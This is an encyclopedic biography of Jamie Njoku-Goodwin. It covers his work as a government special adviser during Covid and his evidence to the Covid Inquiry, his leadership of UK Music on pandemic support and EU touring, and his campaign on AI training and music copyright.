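# Jamie Njoku-Goodwin: political adviser, chief executive of UK Music and Downing Street strategist

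## Early career and work as a government adviser, 2013 to 2020

Jamie Njoku-Goodwin is a British political adviser and music industry executive. He advised the Conservative minister Matt Hancock in two government departments, ran the trade body UK Music for three years, and then became director of strategy to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. His main posts, taken from his own account and from the Wikipedia article *Jamie Njoku-Goodwin*, are:

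- 2013 to 2016: press team at Conservative Campaign Headquarters
- Summer 2016: Theresa May's campaign for the Conservative leadership
- August 2016 to January 2018: CT Group, a political research and campaigns consultancy
- January to July 2018: special adviser at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS)
- July 2018 to September 2020: special adviser at the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC)
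- October 2020 to 2023: chief executive of UK Music
- 2023 to 2024: director of strategy at No 10, the Prime Minister's office at 10 Downing Street

UK Music is an umbrella body that lobbies government on behalf of its members, which are trade bodies of the UK music industry. These bodies represent songwriters, performers, record labels and the collecting societies that gather royalties for rights holders.

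The fullest source for his years in government is a 27-page written statement that Njoku-Goodwin (2023) gave to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the independent public inquiry into the country's handling of the pandemic, in September 2023, three years after leaving DHSC. The Inquiry had asked about his part in decisions from January 2020 onwards, especially in the first twelve weeks of that year. The statement is a participant's account, and it is noticeably more favourable to his own department than to some of the bodies around it.

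He graduated from the University of Nottingham with a first-class degree in music in 2012 and a master's in international relations in 2013. He then moved back to London to join the Conservative press team. After May's leadership campaign he joined CT Group, the firm of the political strategist Lynton Crosby, where he worked on political and corporate campaigns in Britain and abroad. Hancock hired him in January 2018 on becoming Culture Secretary, the minister in charge of DCMS, which was then responsible for music policy. Six months later Hancock became Health Secretary and asked him to move with him to DHSC. He went there with experience in campaigns and the press but no background in medicine or public health.

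### The work of a special adviser

A special adviser is a political appointee who advises a minister and, unlike other civil servants, need not be politically impartial. Njoku-Goodwin wrote that the job could involve anything from sitting in on a meeting between Hancock and the Prime Minister to carrying Hancock's bag. Four advisers shared an office at DHSC during the pandemic. Allan Nixon dealt with Parliament, Emma Deans with policy and Ed Taylor with data, while Njoku-Goodwin handled the media and political strategy.

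He spent much of his time on the phone to journalists. Reporters got the facts from the department's press office and came to him for background or a quotation, which he drafted and agreed with the press office. He also went to meetings with Hancock, where he mostly listened, asked officials to clarify things, and advised Hancock afterwards. At the early meetings of COBRA, the government's emergency committee, he was there to work out how the press might treat what he heard.

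Njoku-Goodwin was also, in his words, "a kind of early warning system". Officials often came to him before they approached Hancock, and he gave them "steers", meaning his guess at how Hancock would react to a proposal. He did the same for the No 10 press operation, advisers in other departments and party headquarters.

Njoku-Goodwin never attended the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) or NERVTAG, the expert group on new respiratory viruses. But DHSC required political sign-off before it released their minutes, and he gave it. He read the minutes late at night, looking for possible news stories. In those of NERVTAG's meeting of 13 March 2020, he picked out three: reinfection rates, the definition of Covid symptoms, and how long people should isolate. He then asked the communications team to prepare explanations before journalists rang. He wrote that he did this to get ahead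 of the coverage, and never to hold minutes back or amend them.

Njoku-Goodwin says he made no operational or policy decisions and had no decision-making role on any policy committee. He briefed Hancock and other ministers before the daily press conferences at No 10, but not the scientific advisers who stood beside them, because he thought the advisers were there to give factual answers, not political ones. He also says he never briefed the media on the advisers' behalf. He once mentioned to Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, that a journalist was writing a profile of him, and Whitty wanted nothing to do with it.

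Advising and deciding were less separate than this suggests. When officials prepared formal advice, Njoku-Goodwin sometimes started the process by telling them what ministers wanted and why, and added his own notes to the finished paper before it went to Hancock. In this way he influenced which questions officials worked on, though he did not take the decisions himself.

### Vaccines, care homes and the testing target

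Njoku-Goodwin first heard of an outbreak in Wuhan in early to mid-January 2020, at the end of a departmental meeting about winter flu. He began to take it seriously on the evening of 21 January, when Hancock rang to discuss it. DHSC was about to raise its threat level from "very low" to "low". Two days later he commissioned advice from the department on what it could do to develop a vaccine.

On 25 January he heard Robin Shattock, a professor at Imperial College London, tell BBC radio's *Today* programme that vaccine researchers could move quickly from animal to human studies if somebody asked them to. He messaged Hancock and senior civil servants on WhatsApp, arguing that the government should start on a vaccine at once, before anyone knew whether there would be a full pandemic. Hancock agreed. They were still pressing for faster work on 17 April, when Hancock felt that DHSC lacked urgency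 and Njoku-Goodwin set out the public health, economic and political reasons for speed.

It was a good argument, because an early start would save months if the threat persisted, and little would be lost if it faded. In December 2020 Britain became the first country to approve a Covid vaccine and begin vaccinating. It is harder to judge how much the argument contributed, because Njoku-Goodwin does not say what came of the advice he commissioned in January, and many other people were working towards the same goal.

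His message about care homes is better known, because a lawyer read it out while Hancock was giving evidence. RTÉ's *Hancock was warned that 'focused effort' was needed for care home testing* reports that Njoku-Goodwin sent it to Hancock on WhatsApp on 4 April 2020. He noted that the government was testing hospital admissions and clinical patients at risk, and asked whether it also needed a push on testing people in care. He acknowledged that the issue was complex and that those dying in care homes were often "near the end regardless", but worried that if many of them died there would be "front pages demanding why we weren't testing people in care homes". Hancock replied asking for "rapid advice on this tying together all the angles".

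Hancock told the Inquiry that care homes had less testing than many people wanted because the country did not have enough tests. Clinicians decided who got them first, and he would not have interfered with that. He was then asked about the phrase "near the end regardless", since care homes also house disabled people who have lived there from a young age. Hancock said he had those residents at the front of his mind, and that his failure to correct his adviser did not imply otherwise. He praised Njoku-Goodwin as "one of the most exceptional public servants", but said his adviser had approached the issue "from a comms angle".

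That is a fair description of the message, in which Njoku-Goodwin focused more on headlines than on the danger to residents. But he also identified a real gap in early April and raised it with the one person who could order work on it. Both follow from the job as he describes it, in which an adviser looks for trouble by imagining the next day's newspapers. He had raised the lack of detailed data on cases in a similar way. Singapore could reportedly see exactly where its infections were, and he told colleagues that such data would improve the response and that the media would soon ask why Britain did not have it.

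The shortage of tests also led Hancock to set a target of 100,000 tests a day by the end of April 2020, which Njoku-Goodwin said was meant to "galvanize the system into action". The government declared that it had met the target. Critics objected to its counting method because the final day's total included kits that it had posted to people's homes or sent to other sites, and that no laboratory had yet processed. Without those kits, the total was below 100,000.

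Njoku-Goodwin wrote that the government reached the target, but he did not address the objection. He argues that the number was arbitrary and that the purpose was to build capacity, which the country badly needed and which he credits with saving "countless lives". Capacity did grow, later passing a million tests a day. His argument justifies setting a target but does not answer the complaint about the announcement, because a government can use a target to expand laboratory capacity and still be tempted to count generously on the day it falls due.

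### His criticisms of Public Health England

He criticises Public Health England (PHE), the agency then responsible for public health in England, more than any other British body. He praises its staff, calls its work after the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury "superb", and credits it with developing a Covid test within weeks, faster than almost any other country. But he argues that PHE had two jobs, improving everyday health by reducing smoking and obesity, and preparing for rare disasters, and that it could not manage the second once the disaster reached national scale. Sir Chris Wormald, the most senior civil servant at DHSC, told him that the agency was good at small battles and bad at "one big war".

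His first example is testing. PHE had a test but did not build the laboratory capacity to use it widely, and in his account it refused to bring in private companies. Hancock grew so frustrated that he took responsibility for testing away from the agency. Similarly, PHE traced contacts well for a handful of cases but could not keep up once there were thousands.

His sharpest criticism is of the daily death figures. In July 2020 it emerged that PHE was counting as a Covid death anyone who had tested positive and later died, whatever the cause. Under that rule, a person who recovered from Covid in March and was killed by a bus six months later would count as a Covid death, which he calls "clearly absurd". PHE replied that the World Health Organization had set no time limit, and that the vast majority of the deaths it counted also had Covid on their registration records. His bus example shows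 that the definition was bad and that the error would grow as more people recovered. PHE's answer suggests that the definition had not yet distorted the total much.

He blames PHE for failing to expand testing and for turning private firms away, yet he also writes of the growth to mass testing, "I do not believe it could have been done faster". These claims are in tension, because if PHE's refusal caused delays, a different decision would have reduced them. According to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*, the Inquiry's November 2026 report on testing found that Britain had a reliable test in January 2020 but lacked coordinated laboratory capacity, which led to a halt in widespread community testing by March. Policymakers then had little data on how the virus was spreading. That finding supports his criticism of the system better than his belief that testing could not have expanded faster.

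### Lessons for the next pandemic

Njoku-Goodwin traces many of the mistakes of 2020 to three false beliefs about the virus that were also widely held abroad. The first was that people without symptoms could not spread it, and hospitals relied on this belief when they discharged patients to care homes. The second was that the virus travelled in droplets and not through the air, which affected which protective equipment the government bought and what kind of distancing it required. The third was that people who had caught it once were very unlikely to catch it again, so officials spent a great deal of time and money on antibody tests, hoping that a positive result would let people mix freely. He does not blame the scientists, who had very little information, much of it from China and unreliable.

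His first recommendation is to put early research and data gathering ahead of almost everything else. He also wants the country to keep a mass testing system ready to expand immediately, since testing and tracing work best when cases are few. He thinks vaccines should come even faster, with manufacturing capacity already in place and a quicker regulatory process that does not compromise safety. Good testing lets a government delay or avoid a lockdown, and an early vaccine lets it end one sooner. He warns against copying the lessons of Covid too literally, because Britain had prepared for flu and then faced a coronavirus, and the next disease may be different again.

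### His claims and the Inquiry's findings

Njoku-Goodwin wrote that, as far as he was aware, there was "never a herd immunity strategy in place", nor any work on one. Herd immunity is the point at which so many people are immune that a disease can no longer spread easily. He argued that such a strategy would have run counter to the effort to shield vulnerable people. This argument is not very persuasive, since a government could shield the vulnerable while letting the infection spread among everyone else.

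The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, which accompanied its November 2025 report on political decision-making, supports him better. The Inquiry describes the government's initial approach as slowing the spread of the virus, and does not list mass infection as an aim. But Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser in 2020, said in the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* that experts had "advised us to do almost nothing" because the country would reach "natural herd immunity" by September.

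Both accounts could be accurate, because scientists may expect an epidemic to end in herd immunity without any minister adopting it as a goal. Njoku-Goodwin's denial that herd immunity was a strategy does not settle what the advisers expected to happen. He himself quotes SAGE's minutes of 13 March 2020, which record a unanimous view that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak.

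He also claims that there was no "viable alternative" to the restrictions of 2020, although lockdown "came at a huge cost". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry partly agrees. It rejects the criticism that ministers were wrong to impose a lockdown on 23 March 2020, because by then the growth in infections would otherwise have led to an unacceptable loss of life. But it holds the four governments of the UK responsible for getting into that position. If they had brought in the milder restrictions of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. Failing that, it should have come a week earlier, which by the Inquiry's modelling would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The head of the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 about how the report presented its modelling.

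Njoku-Goodwin fell ill with Covid and was off work from 19 March, and by the time he recovered the country was in lockdown. He says he cannot comment on how ministers reached that decision, only that until he went off sick, the scientific advice he was reading was against a lockdown.

On some smaller matters he and the Inquiry are further apart:

- He says that briefings from DHSC described Britain as one of the best-prepared countries, and that this became a key part of the government's public message in the early weeks. The Inquiry found that "misleading assurances" from DHSC had helped to hide the scale of the threat. He accepts that the claim rested on plans for flu.
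- He describes the easing of restrictions in the summer of 2020 as gradual. The Inquiry found that England lifted most of them on 4 July against advice that this was high-risk, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland moved more slowly.
- He remembers government departments as "one big team", with some tension and some anonymous briefing against Hancock. The Inquiry found a "toxic and chaotic culture" at the centre of the UK government.

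Njoku-Goodwin and the Inquiry agree more closely about public messages. He describes a constant choice between rules simple enough to remember and rules detailed enough to cover real life, such as whether a guest in the garden could go indoors to use the toilet. Interviewers put such cases to ministers on air. Ministers looked incompetent if they did not know the answer, and made the rules more complicated if they improvised one. The Inquiry found that complex and shifting rules left people unsure what applied to them. It judged the "Stay At Home" campaign effective, but noted that such a simple message could discourage people who needed medical help from seeking it, a drawback Njoku-Goodwin does not mention.

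The Inquiry also severely criticised the government's decisions in autumn 2020, saying that a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the national lockdown that began in England on 5 November. Njoku-Goodwin had no official part in those decisions. He left DHSC in September and started at UK Music in October, but he kept exchanging WhatsApp messages with Hancock and occasionally gave him informal political advice, he says without access to privileged information.

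## Leading UK Music, 2020 to 2023

### The appointment

UK Music announced Njoku-Goodwin as its new chief executive on 14 September 2020, after a search that drew more than 200 applicants. He succeeded Michael Dugher, a former Labour MP, who had stood down in January. Tom Kiehl, acting chief executive since February, returned to being deputy. Njoku-Goodwin had spent his working life in politics, but according to the trade magazine Music Week's *Meet Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, UK Music's new chief executive*, he was also a trained pianist and conductor who already sat on the advisory boards of the London Philharmonic Orchestra and English National Opera.

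Njoku-Goodwin started as chief executive of UK Music in October 2020. He gave that month in his statement to the Covid Inquiry, as did UK Music in its original press release, which appears in Record of the Day's *UK Music appoints Jamie Njoku-Goodwin as new Chief Executive*. Music Week's *UK Music CEO Jamie Njoku-Goodwin exits to become PM Rishi Sunak's director* and Far Out's *UK Music CEO Jamie Njoku-Goodwin appointed Prime Minister's 'Director of Strategy'* give September, probably because the appointment was announced that month.

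When Njoku-Goodwin joined UK Music, its chair was Tom Watson, a former deputy leader of the opposing Labour Party, whom the board had confirmed in March 2020. UK Music (2020) said that more than 80 people had applied, and that a six-member panel from across its member organisations had picked him from a shortlist of six.

The choice still caused a row. Music Week's *UK Music defends appointment of Tom Watson as chair of trade body* reported that the BPI, which represents record labels, was the only member to vote against Watson. It doubted that he could win help from a Conservative government he had spent so long opposing. Other critics, including the industry veteran Mike Batt, organised a campaign against him, reportedly objecting to his lack of relevant experience and his part in Operation Midland, a police investigation into child abuse allegations that proved false. Watson disputed the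 accuracy of an official police report that criticised his influence on the investigation.

Cooke (2020), in *UK Music confirms new CEO*, called hiring a Conservative adviser "a solid response" to the BPI's worry. UK Music's press release emphasised Njoku-Goodwin's "unrivalled political connections", though the organisation did not describe the appointment as a balancing act. The choice seems to have worked. Music Week found no sign of dissent among the member bodies, and both the BPI's chief executive and Labour's shadow culture secretary welcomed him. The drawback was that neither of UK Music's two leaders now came from the music business. Cooke thought this might even help, because the members were already arguing about streaming income and neither man belonged to any side.

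### Speaking for members who disagree

UK Music had ten members in 2022. The BPI and AIM represent record labels, the Featured Artists Coalition and the Musicians' Union represent performers, and the Ivors Academy represents songwriters. Other members represent publishers, managers and producers, and two are collecting societies, PPL and PRS for Music. A group for concert promoters and venues left UK Music during the pandemic to form a separate organisation called LIVE. UK Music continued to lobby for live music alongside LIVE.

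Members like these often want different things. Complete Music Update's *UK Music boss announces his departure* (2023) explains that UK Music can only work on music rights where all the relevant parts of the industry agree. They disagreed, for example, over how to share streaming income. When a streaming service pays for a song, the money is split between some combination of label, performer, publisher and songwriter, so a bigger share for one usually means a smaller share for another. Many music-makers wanted politicians to force labels and publishers to change their practices. Both sides had seats on UK Music's board, so the organisation mostly stayed out of one of the industry's biggest political arguments of those years.

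This also helps to explain why Njoku-Goodwin did campaign for pandemic support, event insurance and easier touring in Europe. All three had to come from the government, and no member stood to lose from them. The same was broadly true of his later campaign on AI and copyright.

### Pandemic support and the return of live music

The government had promised £1.57 billion for culture and heritage before Njoku-Goodwin arrived. *New UK Music boss sets out case for increased COVID support* (Cooke, 2020) covered his first policy statement on 9 October. He thanked ministers for that money and asked for more, pointing out that 72% of people in the industry were self-employed and that much of the available support did not reach them. He also wanted an "indicative date" for reopening venues, a provisional date that businesses could plan around. Cooke found the statement much more reserved than those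 of other music bodies, and guessed that he did not want to damage his relationships in government by talking too tough.

He set out a fuller list in January 2021, when UK Music published a report called *Let the Music Play: Save Our Summer 2021*. Record of the Day's *UK Music unveils new report outlining strategy to restart live music industry* (2021) lists its six requests:

- an indicative date for restarting at full capacity
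- a government-backed insurance scheme
- targeted financial support
- a longer VAT cut on tickets
- permission for festivals to carry over the licence fees they had paid to councils for 2020
- longer relief from business rates, the tax on commercial property

He gave evidence the same day to MPs investigating the future of festivals, just after the government had announced another lockdown. The transcript, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021), shows that he concentrated on the date and the insurance.

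Paul Reed, who ran the Association of Independent Festivals, told the MPs that staging a festival cost about £420,000 for 5,000 people and £12.5 million for 70,000. Organisers had to commit much of that money months in advance, and no insurer would cover them against Covid. Njoku-Goodwin warned that major cancellations would begin within weeks. Germany had set up a €2.5 billion cancellation fund and Austria a €300 million one, and he feared that British musicians and crews would go abroad for work.

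Ministers wanted insurance to be the only remaining obstacle before they stepped in, as it had been when they set up a scheme for film and television. But festivals could not get everything else ready without insurance. Njoku-Goodwin replied that the industry was already running testing pilots and working with officials on safety guidance, and that festivals would still cancel if they had no financial security.

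In January, he argued that the government could now work out a date from its target of 2 million vaccinations a week. He told the MPs that he would have answered very differently four or five months earlier, when there was no vaccine and no end in sight. Yet in October he had already asked for a date, which was a much less reasonable request because Britain had not yet approved any vaccine.

He got a proposed date for the return of large events, 21 June 2021, but the government did not lift restrictions in England until 19 July. The Culture Recovery Fund, which distributed much of the original money, had grown to £2 billion by August 2021. By then, according to DCMS, it had awarded more than £200 million to over 800 music organisations, including more than £21 million to festivals. These grants went to organisations, so they did not necessarily help the freelancers he had spoken up for in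 October.

The government took longer to act on insurance. The culture committee called for urgent action in May, as Record of the Day's *UK Music Chief Executive welcomes DCMS Select Committee call* (2021) reports. In June the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, also backed an insurance scheme, and Njoku-Goodwin spoke of an "existential threat" to festivals. Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, announced a scheme on 5 August.

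The UK government's *Government-backed insurance scheme to give boost to events industry* describes a scheme under which organisers could buy cover from insurers in the Lloyd's market between September 2021 and September 2022. If Covid restrictions made an event illegal, the organiser would pay an agreed excess, and the government and insurers would share the rest. The government's share would start at 95% of each claim and rise to 100% as the insurers' losses mounted.

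UK Music (2021) called the scheme a "major victory". Njoku-Goodwin thanked ministers warmly but warned that the scheme covered only a full lockdown, and that enforced social distancing would still make events unviable. The government's press release quoted his thanks but omitted the warning.

He was right about the gap, and the scheme was also late. Peirson-Hagger (2021) pointed out in *Why the government's live events reinsurance scheme is too little, too late* that organisers had already cancelled more than half of that summer's festivals. The cover was also expensive. ArtsProfessional reported in 2022 that it came to 5% of a festival's overall costs, while most independent festivals made margins of less than 10%. Reed told the magazine that he knew of no festival that had bought it.

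An official evaluation came to a similar conclusion. DCMS's *Process evaluation report* (2025) dates the evaluation to June 2023, but the department did not publish it until February 2025. ArtsProfessional's *Live events reinsurance scheme 'limited by late introduction'* summarises its findings. The scheme covered 169 events, 47 of them live music, and used about 15% of the £800 million available. There was one claim, for £190,000. By September 2021 vaccination had made another legal shutdown look unlikely, and organisers were more worried about limits on capacity.

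Reed also said that nobody in live music had used the scheme. The 47 events contradict that, but he was probably close to the truth about festivals. Njoku-Goodwin won the policy he had asked for, but it did very little for the people he wanted it to help, largely because of its timing. The scheme opened in September, too late to save the summer. If it had been announced in January, it could have protected decisions that organisers were about to make.

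### Touring in the European Union

The trade deal that Britain and the EU agreed in December 2020 made no special provision for touring performers. Musicians now needed visas or work permits in some countries, and the lorries carrying their equipment could make only three stops in the EU before returning to Britain. Njoku-Goodwin told MPs in January that fixing this was a priority and that the government should do it through the further agreements it was planning with the EU.

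On 24 March 2021 Boris Johnson told a committee of senior MPs that the government was working "flat out" on the problem and that "we must fix it". Njoku-Goodwin welcomed the promise and wrote to the Culture Secretary, Oliver Dowden, the following Monday. PoliticsHome's *Musicians Forced To Cancel EU Gigs "Every Day" Due To Brexit Demand* reports that he asked for regular updates on the talks with individual countries, so that the industry could support them with its own lobbying. He also wanted a "transition touring fund" to help musicians and crews with the new costs, and pointed out that the fishing industry had received £23 million in January to adjust to new export rules. He argued that it made no sense for musicians to have "the British state subsidising them to be silent" when European concert halls would pay them to play.

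Njoku-Goodwin had told MPs that music was worth £5.8 billion and fishing £1.4 billion. The comparison was a good one, because the government had accepted that it should help fish exporters with the costs of Brexit. It was hard to see why it should refuse musicians, particularly when small bands had so little money to absorb those costs. Size alone does not show that an industry needs help, since a bigger one may be better able to look after itself.

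Replying to PoliticsHome, a government spokesperson said that a working group, which included UK Music, would produce guidance for artists, and that ministers would look at proposals for an export office. The spokesperson did not mention a fund.

In August 2021 the UK government said that 19 of the 27 EU member states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, had confirmed that musicians did not need visas or work permits for some short tours. Njoku-Goodwin responded for UK Music that progress was "starting to be made", but that eight countries still required permits and nobody had solved the problem with lorries. Cooke (2021) complained more bluntly, in *Cross-party group of MPs calls for urgent action on post-Brexit touring bureaucracy*, that ministers were listing countries where Brexit had created no new paperwork and presenting them as wins. The list still helped bands plan tours,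 but it did not remove the barriers in the other countries.

Njoku-Goodwin asked for a support package again in November 2021. In July 2022, a cross-party group of MPs and peers took up the cause in a report, which UK Music promoted in *Government Urged To Appoint New Touring Tsar To Remove Barriers To EU* (2022). According to BBC News' *Government urged to fix touring 'crisis' in Europe*, the group wanted a "touring tsar", an agreement with the EU to exempt cultural tours from red tape, and a temporary support fund. Njoku-Goodwin had first asked for a fund 16 months before the report. An MP wrote to the culture department about the report that September and had to ask in Parliament when he would get an answer. The department apologised for the delay, according to Parallel Parliament's *Members correspondence*.

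The clearest failure of his time at UK Music was on touring in Europe after Brexit. He tried to solve the problem, but neither he nor his successors have done so. Complete Music Update's *No "tangible progress" on Brexit touring barriers, say "alarmed" MPs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 ministers still agreed that too many performers faced barriers in Europe, but could show little progress.

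### Education, diversity and tourism

Njoku-Goodwin worked on music education through the expert panel for the National Plan for Music Education, rather than through a public campaign. The plan is the government's plan for music teaching in England, and a new version was published in 2022. Music Week credits him with "a key role" in drawing it up. The panel gave him a more direct way to influence the government than he had on touring, but panels work collectively, so it is hard to say which parts of the plan, if any, were his.

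On the day he was appointed, Njoku-Goodwin named diversity as one of the industry's big challenges. Addressing this was mainly up to the industry, and UK Music's Diversity Taskforce guided the work. Music Week says he "boosted" it, and the Music Publishers Association thanked him for supporting it. Neither gives a figure for how the workforce changed, so it is difficult to tell how much he achieved.

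Njoku-Goodwin aimed his case for music tourism mostly at councils. UK Music's *Here, There and Everywhere*, published in July 2022, contained the organisation's first music tourism statistics since 2019 and a toolkit showing towns and cities how they could use music to help their local economies. He had also used tourism to lobby ministers. In January 2021 he told MPs that music tourists had spent £4.7 billion in 2019, and stressed that they had spent it across the country, not just in London.

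### The economic figures

Njoku-Goodwin rarely made a request without a number attached. These are the main ones:

| When he used it | Figure | Year it describes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | £5.2 billion for the economy and 190,000 jobs | 2018 |
| January 2021 | £5.8 billion for the economy and 200,000 jobs | 2019 |
| January 2021 | £4.7 billion of spending through music tourism | 2019 |
| January 2021 | Up to £2 billion of festival activity, if festivals went ahead | 2021 (forecast) |
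| March 2021 | £2.9 billion of exports | 2019 |
| By August 2023 | 1.1 million music visitors to the UK | 2022 |

The figures are UK Music's own, and those for the economy, jobs and exports come from its annual economic report, *Music by Numbers*. The industry's reported contribution rose from £5.2 billion to £5.8 billion because UK Music replaced its 2018 figures with those for 2019. The rise did not reflect growth in his first few months, when much of the industry had shut down. He and his colleagues usually made clear that the £5.8 billion predated the pandemic by describing it as the industry's contribution before Covid or "in normal times".

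A trade body has an interest in making its industry look large. The numbers also did not measure how much of this activity would disappear without government help, which was what ministers most needed to know. The £2 billion forecast came closest to measuring this, but it depended on how many festivals would have gone ahead anyway.

### What colleagues credited him with

Record of the Day's *Members of the UK Music have thanked Chief Executive Jamie Njoku-Goodwin* collects the tributes that the member bodies published when Njoku-Goodwin left for Downing Street in 2023. The Music Managers Forum praised his work on touring costs, including the price of US visas. The Music Producers Guild said he had led the push for a cap on recording studios' energy prices in 2022. The Music Publishers Association called him "instrumental" in the government's Covid support packages and in the defeat of a proposed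 copyright exception for AI.

Farewell messages are rarely critical, and these came from organisations he had spent three years working for. The public record shows that he argued for Covid support in statements, in a report and before MPs, but not that he secured it. The largest sum was in place before he started, and many others were pressing for the rest, including two committees of MPs and LIVE, which said it had been calling for event insurance since the start of the pandemic.

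The tributes are better evidence of how he got on with UK Music's members. Performers and record labels had been on opposite sides over streaming, but the Musicians' Union called him "a uniting force" and the BPI praised his leadership. AIM's chief executive said bringing the industry's many voices together could be "an unenviable task". Staying out of the streaming dispute probably made that task easier, but it meant UK Music could do little for musicians who wanted a larger share of streaming income.

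## The case he made on AI and music copyright

Developers train generative AI to produce new text, images or music by feeding it existing works, from which it learns patterns. Njoku-Goodwin often called this training "ingestion". It involves copying the works, which in Britain normally requires permission from the rights holders. From the summer of 2022 he campaigned to keep that requirement.

### The 2022 plan and "music laundering"

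A text and data mining (TDM) exception lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission. Britain already had a narrow one, in section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*. It covers anyone with lawful access to a work, but only for non-commercial research. A company that wanted to train a music generator and sell the results could not rely on it.

On 28 June 2022 the government announced that it would extend the exception to cover commercial uses. According to the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, owners could still charge for access to their works, but could no longer charge extra for mining them. The plan also covered database rights and gave owners no way to opt out, as Fintech and Digital Assets' *UK Government to Consult AI Firms and Creative Sector* (2023) explains. A company that had legally obtained a catalogue of recordings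 could therefore have trained a commercial system on it without a training licence. Ministers hoped this would attract AI developers to Britain. They said that some owners did not license their works for mining and that others charged for licences.

In early July Njoku-Goodwin wrote to Nadine Dorries, the Culture Secretary, asking her to reject the plan before it reached legislation. *UK Music calls proposed data mining copyright exception "dangerous and damaging"* (Cooke, 2022) quotes much of the letter. Njoku-Goodwin argued that the creative industries owed much of their success to strong copyright law, and supported this with UK Music's usual economic figures. He said UK Music wanted the AI sector to grow, but not by taking away the rights music companies depended on. Commenting on the letter, he said the plan would "give the green light to music laundering".

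He later told MPs that the phrase meant a company taking other people's music, running it through an AI system, and making money from the result as if it were new. The comparison with money laundering works in one respect, since it can be very hard to trace a generated song back to its sources. But the plan required lawful access, so it would not have given companies a right to train on pirated recordings. His real complaint was that owners would lose the power to refuse this use of their music or charge for it.

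The government dropped the plan after seven months. Mondaq's *UK withdraws plans for broader text and data mining* reports that on 17 January 2023 a House of Lords committee called for an immediate pause. On 1 February George Freeman, the minister responsible for intellectual property, told MPs that the government would not proceed. UK Music's *Cross party MPs support against copyright exception leads to key ministerial announcement* quotes him as saying "these proposals were not correct".

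Njoku-Goodwin had campaigned publicly for this result, but so had many others, and the plan had little support to begin with. In *Copyright & generative AI* (2023), Hayleigh Bosher, a copyright specialist at Brunel University, notes that only 13 of the 88 responses to the government's consultation favoured a broad exception, and that these came largely from researchers, libraries and archives. Bosher also argues that the plan would probably have breached the Berne Convention, an international treaty that requires exceptions to have a specific purpose and not harm owners' interests. Singapore has an exception that covers commercial use, so other governments may read their obligations differently.

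### His evidence to MPs in May 2023

On 10 May 2023 Njoku-Goodwin gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which was studying how to govern AI. He appeared with Paul Fleming, general secretary of the actors' union Equity. Both men worried that the exception might return. In a review for the government on regulating new technologies, Sir Patrick Vallance had recently recommended allowing the mining of available text and images.

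Njoku-Goodwin first distinguished AI used as an "assistive tool" from generative AI. He did not object to assistive tools, which the music industry already used to detect copyright infringement and study audiences. He was concerned about systems that used musicians' work to generate more music.

He then objected to treating music as data. Having worked in the health department, he thought that mining health records could be "absolutely transformative", and he understood why the government wanted to make it easy. But he argued that a song was something a person had created and owned, and that person should decide what happened to it. He suspected that ministers had designed the rule with science in mind and had not meant it to affect the creative industries.

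This was a reasonable criticism of a single rule for everything. But Greg Clark, the committee's chair, had asked whether music differed from text that people publish online, and Njoku-Goodwin answered with the easier contrast of health records. Articles and books also have authors who own the copyright, so his argument would protect them as much as songs.

He also argued that the law should settle permission at the training stage. Once a system had generated thousands of tracks and people had uploaded them, he said, finding the unlawful ones would be like "chasing butterflies in a field". If developers had permission for all their training material, it would be much easier to tell whether the output was legitimate. He did not object to AI-generated music made with permission.

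The difficulty is that copyright law is territorial, so a British rule on training does not bind AI firms when they train their models abroad. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that large firms train their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States, where developers argue that "fair use" lets them copy without a licence. Parliament could require imported models to meet British standards, but the government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of the economic effects of its options, warns that some developers might then delay their products in Britain or withdraw from the market. Njoku-Goodwin did not address this problem at the hearing.

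He wanted developers to get permission through licences. When Clark asked why UK Music did not write a standard agreement, he replied that each rights holder, or their representative, should be free to set a price or refuse. He also firmly opposed compulsory licensing, in which the law lets people use a work for a fixed payment whether or not its owner agrees. In December 2025 an Indian government department proposed a compulsory licence for AI training, with developers paying into a central system that would pass the money to rights holders. This would be much simpler than millions of negotiations, but it would remove the right to refuse, which he cared about most.

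Before the hearing, Njoku-Goodwin had asked UK Music's members whether any technology company had approached them for a licence to train AI, and had received no evidence that any had. He suggested that companies might not want to ask, or might not understand how music licensing worked. He also used the lack of approaches to argue that licensing was not broken, because nobody had complained about it. That is weak evidence, because a lack of complaints doesn't show that a system works if nobody has tried to use it.

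His claim that the AI sector had not asked for the 2022 exception was better supported. Bosher told the committee that technology firms such as IBM and Siemens had not sought one so broad, partly because it would have applied to their own data. But she later wrote in a briefing that technology firms preferred a system with an opt-in or opt-out, so they were not fully content with the existing law.

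Asked which recommendation he most wanted in the committee's report, Njoku-Goodwin said that it should embed the principles of copyright in regulation, and he asked for a duty on developers to record what they train on. He said that lawyers in an ordinary copyright case may argue for a long time about whether a songwriter had ever heard the song they supposedly copied, whereas a database of training material would immediately answer the equivalent question about an AI model. He noted that China had just proposed something similar, and thought it would be "quite strange" for Britain to be less transparent.

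This was his most practical proposal. A survey cited in the government's economic assessment found that 22% of artists had identified their work as used in AI training, while 63% were unsure. People cannot easily sell a licence, or sue for the lack of one, if they do not know who has used their work. A record could show that a system had trained on a song, but a court would still have to decide whether a particular output copied a substantial part of it.

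Njoku-Goodwin also raised the imitation of voices. In the 1980s Bette Midler refused to let Ford use one of her songs in an advertisement, so the company hired a singer who sounded like her, and she sued. He said that Britain lacked the image and personality rights that existed in the United States, and he expected AI imitation to become much more common, as it has. In March 2026 Complete Music Update reported that Sony Music had asked streaming platforms to remove more than 135,000 tracks containing unapproved AI copies of its artists' voices.

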